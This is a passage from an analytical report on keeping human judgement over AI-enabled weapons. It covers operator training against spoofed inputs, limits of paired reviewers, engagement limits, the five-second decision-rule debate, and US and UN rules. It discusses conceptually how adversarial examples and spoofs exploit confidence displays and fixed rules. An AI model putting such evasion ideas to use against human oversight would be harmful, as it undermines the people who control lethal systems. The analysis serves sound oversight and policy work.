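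To save viewers' attention, the interface gave a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence fell below a set level. This is sensible for ordinary uncertainty, but in one recording a drone was highly confident about mist that did not exist, so viewers got less detail about a false claim. An attacker can exploit the same rule by designing an adversarial example to produce a confident wrong answer.

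A warning that the system is working in unfamiliar conditions may be more useful than a confidence score. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group behind the five-second proposal, wants developers to supply a "model card" before the Pentagon buys a system. The card would list the training data and its gaps, known failures, and uncertified uses. The group cites Maven's image-recognition software, which was trained on Middle Eastern footage and was of little use over Ukraine until its developers added images from there. An operator who knows about such a gap has reason to doubt a label even when the system reports high confidence. But the warning has to be on the screen, and it won't help if a spoofer imitates familiar conditions.

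Another proposal is to ask for the operator's judgement before showing the machine's, which makes the operator look at the evidence. The aircraft-identification and pathology experiments both used this order, and some participants still abandoned right answers after seeing wrong advice. Neither experiment compared it with showing the advice first, so neither measured how much asking first helps.

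Having operators judge an image before they see the software's answer could do harm when the image is fake. An operator may reach the same wrong conclusion as the software and then take the agreement as confirmation, although both judgements came from the same image.

The drone interface worked better when a drone detected a fault. In one recording, the interface showed a request for manual control after a drone's return command failed, and a blinking icon drew attention to the request. All but one of the experts noticed the failure and said they would have taken over. A well-made false signal would not trigger such a request because the drone would detect no fault.

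### Training people to expect false inputs

Trainers can give operators a reason to doubt by inserting false tracks into exercises or routine work and revealing them afterwards. Some airport X-ray machines already do this by adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags. The method makes false inputs less rare and lets operators learn which ones they missed. In the flight-simulator experiments, people whose software varied in reliability caught more of its failures, which suggests that regular reminders of failure keep people checking.

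The earlier example of an operator with a *d′* of about 1.9 shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the operator cannot tell test inputs from real ones, considers a miss and a mistaken doubt equally bad, and sets the criterion accordingly.

| Share of feeds that are false, including tests | False feeds caught | True feeds doubted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no tests) | 0.4% | Almost none |
| 2% | 14% | 0.1% |
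| 10% | 42% | 1.8% |

These figures are illustrative. The tests move the operator's criterion but don't by themselves make false feeds easier to recognize. If fakes are so good that *d′* is only 0.2, the same operator would miss nearly all of them, even under the conditions in the bottom row. Training improves *d′* only if it teaches people a check that separates true from false, and an opponent may use a kind of fake that the trainers didn't anticipate.

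Inserting false tracks into live systems is also dangerous. The 1979 alarm began when a simulated attack reached a live warning display. A battery that could fire at a test track would need a reliable block on firing, but that block would be unacceptable during a real attack.

Certification could ensure that operators have this training before they use a weapon. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), published by the US Army War College, proposes a formal qualification for people who plan attacks with autonomous weapons or operate them. Candidates would take classes and pass simulated missions, as the Army's joint fires observers do. The missions would need to include cases where the right action is to reject the machine's output. Otherwise, candidates could qualify just by showing that they can operate the equipment quickly, a skill the Patriot crews of 2003 also had.

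The proposal includes no trial, so there is no measure of how many errors it would prevent. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but the experiment did not show that their training was the cause. Certification also loses value if people change jobs soon after earning it, as Hawley found with Patriot crews.

Deveraux also wants a database of mishaps, similar to those used in aviation safety. The idea has support in Congress, where a draft law would create a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Such a record could have helped before 2003, when information about Patriot's classification errors was not reaching its crews. However, it can include only the errors that someone discovers, so successful spoofs may be missing.

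### Whether two reviewers are independent

A second reviewer might see what a tired or busy colleague missed. If each reviewer misses 40% of false feeds and their misses are independent, only 16% will get past both.

Two people looking at the same screen are not independent in this way. Suppose 30% of false feeds leave no visible sign on the display. Neither reviewer can catch those, however careful they are. If *h* is the share with no visible sign, and *m* is each reviewer's chance of missing one of the others, both will miss

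$$h + (1 - h)m^2$$

An individual miss rate of 40% implies that *m* is about 14%. About 31% of false feeds then get past both reviewers, so adding the second reviewer removes less than a quarter of the misses. The real benefit could be smaller if the second reviewer knows the first one's answer, or if each expects the other to be careful. In earlier visual-search research, people did not detect rare targets better when they searched in pairs.

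A second reviewer is more useful if they have a different source of information, such as another radar or a direct line to air traffic control. Without a separate source, even a large team can share one person's mistake, as the Vincennes crew did.

Commanders also have to decide what happens when reviewers disagree. Suppose two reviewers see different evidence, and each doubts 60% of false feeds and 5% of true ones. If either can halt an attack, they stop 84% of attacks on false targets and nearly 10% of those on real ones. If both must agree to halt it, they stop only 36% of attacks on false targets, compared with 60% for one reviewer alone. Letting either person halt the attack makes sense for a planned strike on a building, but during a missile attack, the extra halts could lead to deaths.

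### Limits on the weapon

Limits on a weapon can reduce harm even when every person and sensor accepts the false input. If a system must halt after *M* shots, the number of wrong engagements is

$$N = \min(M,\; r \times d)$$

where *r* is the firing rate and *d* is the delay before someone stops it. With a limit of two shots before a person had to renew permission, the battery that made six wrong engagements in 30 seconds would make two. Across 20 batteries, the total would fall from 120 to 40.

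The same two-shot limit would slow the crew's response to a real attack. Against eight missiles, with one interceptor for each, the crew would have to renew permission three times. At five seconds each, the renewals would take 15 of the 20 seconds available in the airfield example. The limit also does not protect the first airliner.

Time limits keep a weapon from acting on an approval that no longer fits the situation. An example is the drone swarm that a brigade sent against tanks its reconnaissance aircraft had seen 20 minutes earlier. At 30 km/h, a tank could have moved 10 km in any direction by then, so the search area would cover about 314 square kilometres. Limiting the mission to five minutes after the sighting would cut that area to about 20 square kilometres, with far fewer buses and lorries for the drones to mistake for tanks.

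Geographic limits work in a similar way. Deveraux cites an American paper submitted to the UN in 2018 that compared an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters with artillery fired at the same area. The comparison is reasonable if everything inside the boundary is a military target. If a spoofed or outdated report has put the boundary around a school, the weapon will stay inside it and still attack the wrong place.

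Commanders can also limit what the weapon may attack. Deveraux discusses allowing only targets that are easy to tell from civilian objects, such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles, and excluding people and wheeled vehicles. This reduces the harm from ordinary misidentification. It does little against decoys, since an enemy can build a fake tank. However, attacking a fake tank in an empty field mostly wastes ammunition. Deveraux prefers limits that suit each mission to a broad ban, which would make the weapons less useful.

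An abort function lets a person stop an attack after launch, but only if someone notices the error while the weapon can still receive the command. The F-15E crew over Kosovo noticed in time, but the Patriot director in 2003 may not have.

A safe default does not depend on anyone noticing an error. A drone that loses contact could return to base, and a battery could hold fire until an operator approves each shot. But an enemy can trigger the default on purpose. If jamming makes every drone return to base, the enemy can defeat an attack without shooting any down.

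### The dispute over the final decision

Some advocates want the law to guarantee a person time to make the final decision before a weapon fires. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a minimum of five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

The group's best argument is that the last person involved may have information that nobody had during planning. The F-15E crew, for example, saw the church steeple only 12 seconds before impact. A person can also recognize some adversarial examples that fool the software. The group also argues that a legal minimum would make human approval normal and require commanders to justify removing it. It accepts that five seconds does not guarantee a good decision and calls it the lower end of what a person needs.

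Five seconds is very short compared with real checking times. The F-15E crew needed about nine seconds even with a clear image of one target, Cummings and her colleagues considered the Patriot operator's 15 seconds too short for an outside check, and officers in 1979 took almost six minutes to rule out an attack. Someone who already has doubts can press a button in five seconds, but can rarely discover in that time that a convincing track is false.

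The group cites the Patriot shootdowns to support its proposal, but they are awkward examples. The shortest estimate of the decision time for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado is close to ten seconds, so a five-second minimum might have changed nothing. The exemption for time-critical defences would probably cover Patriot anyway. In the F/A-18 case, a pause could have helped the director only if the display had shown him that the system was about to fire.

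The proposal makes more sense for drones that search for targets, which can often circle for five seconds with little downside. Scharre, whom the group quotes, argues that a person can often approve targets without adding much delay. But a drone that can circle for five seconds can often circle for 45, so the law could require a real check. Five seconds is a compromise, because some systems can wait much longer and others cannot wait at all.

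Deveraux would spread human judgement across the design, planning and use of a weapon. He argues that debates about whether a person is in the loop focus too much on the moments after someone activates the weapon. By then, people have already built it, chosen its mission and decided where and when it may operate. He thinks a trained staff meets the requirement for human judgement if it has planned a lawful attack and set suitable limits. He cites Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who considers direct control over every part of an engagement impractical in combat.

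One advantage of this view is that planners can have hours to compare sources, while the final operator may have seconds. A late human check can also add errors. The operator described earlier accepted 95% of right recommendations and 80% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, that operator stopped ten wrong attacks and about 48 right ones. The check was worth having only if a wrong attack was nearly five times as bad as a missed right one. That may be true of a strike on a building in a city, but not of an interceptor aimed at an incoming missile over empty desert.

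Planning can also fail. The engineers who wrote Patriot's broad criteria and the officers who told crews to fire early had plenty of time, yet their decisions contributed to the destruction of the Tornado. Planners also cannot see a false signal that an enemy has not yet sent. If their rules are fixed, the enemy can study them and build a false signal that satisfies them all.

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants certification before purchase, and Deveraux wants limits on how long a weapon may operate without human contact. They disagree over attacks that planners have approved and that then proceed without another human decision. The evidence favours a final human check when the operator will see something the planners could not, such as a live image of the target. It gives much less support to a check when the operator sees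 only the symbol the software has produced. In that case, requiring confirmation from an independent source would do more than requiring five seconds for the check.

### What official texts require

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Weapons must complete an engagement within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else end it or get further input from an operator. The directive requires the armed services to make AI in weapons resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing", and it requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off.

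The Department of Defense directive does not set a minimum decision time or require a second sensor. It also exempts some weapons from special review by senior officials, including supervised systems that defend bases or ships with people on them against sudden or very large attacks, provided the systems target objects such as missiles and not people. Other testing and safety rules still apply to these systems. The exemption is understandable because such systems are old and often necessary, but all three shootdowns in 1988 and 2003 involved air defences.

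According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security described the update as still to come. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 requirements may no longer be current. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to warn that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied troops. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or weakened human judgement.

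Congress may put some of the rules into law. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June 2026 that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, fail-safes for manual control, and records of how the system selected targets. Bill text in the U.S. Senate (2026) would also require that operators be able to detect unintended behaviour and shut the system down. None of these requirements would let an operator recognize a false input that the system is handling normally. The House version of the defence bill was less specific, and it was uncertain whether the Senate draft would become law.

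Carrying out rules also requires staff. Liang notes that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting its operational testing office by two-thirds. KJZZ reports that the division that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February. Those guidelines come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, and four of the ten project officials in the GAO's survey said their requirements did not align with them.

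According to Bloomberg News, the unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 says that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but does not supply them.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Under the declaration, which is not legally binding, governments should train people to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias, and should keep the ability to shut down systems that behave unexpectedly.

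UN talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty. Deveraux quotes the 2023 report of the UN group of governmental experts, which concluded that states developing these weapons should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of operations, and should train operators. The limits reduce harm even when nobody notices an error, but the report is not binding.

Governments still disagree about what to call the human role. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a September 2025 joint statement. British military policy uses "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Deveraux quotes Russia's 2024 objection that "meaningful human control" has no general relation to law and only politicizes the talks. The expert group works by consensus, so a single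 government can keep the phrase out of an agreed text.
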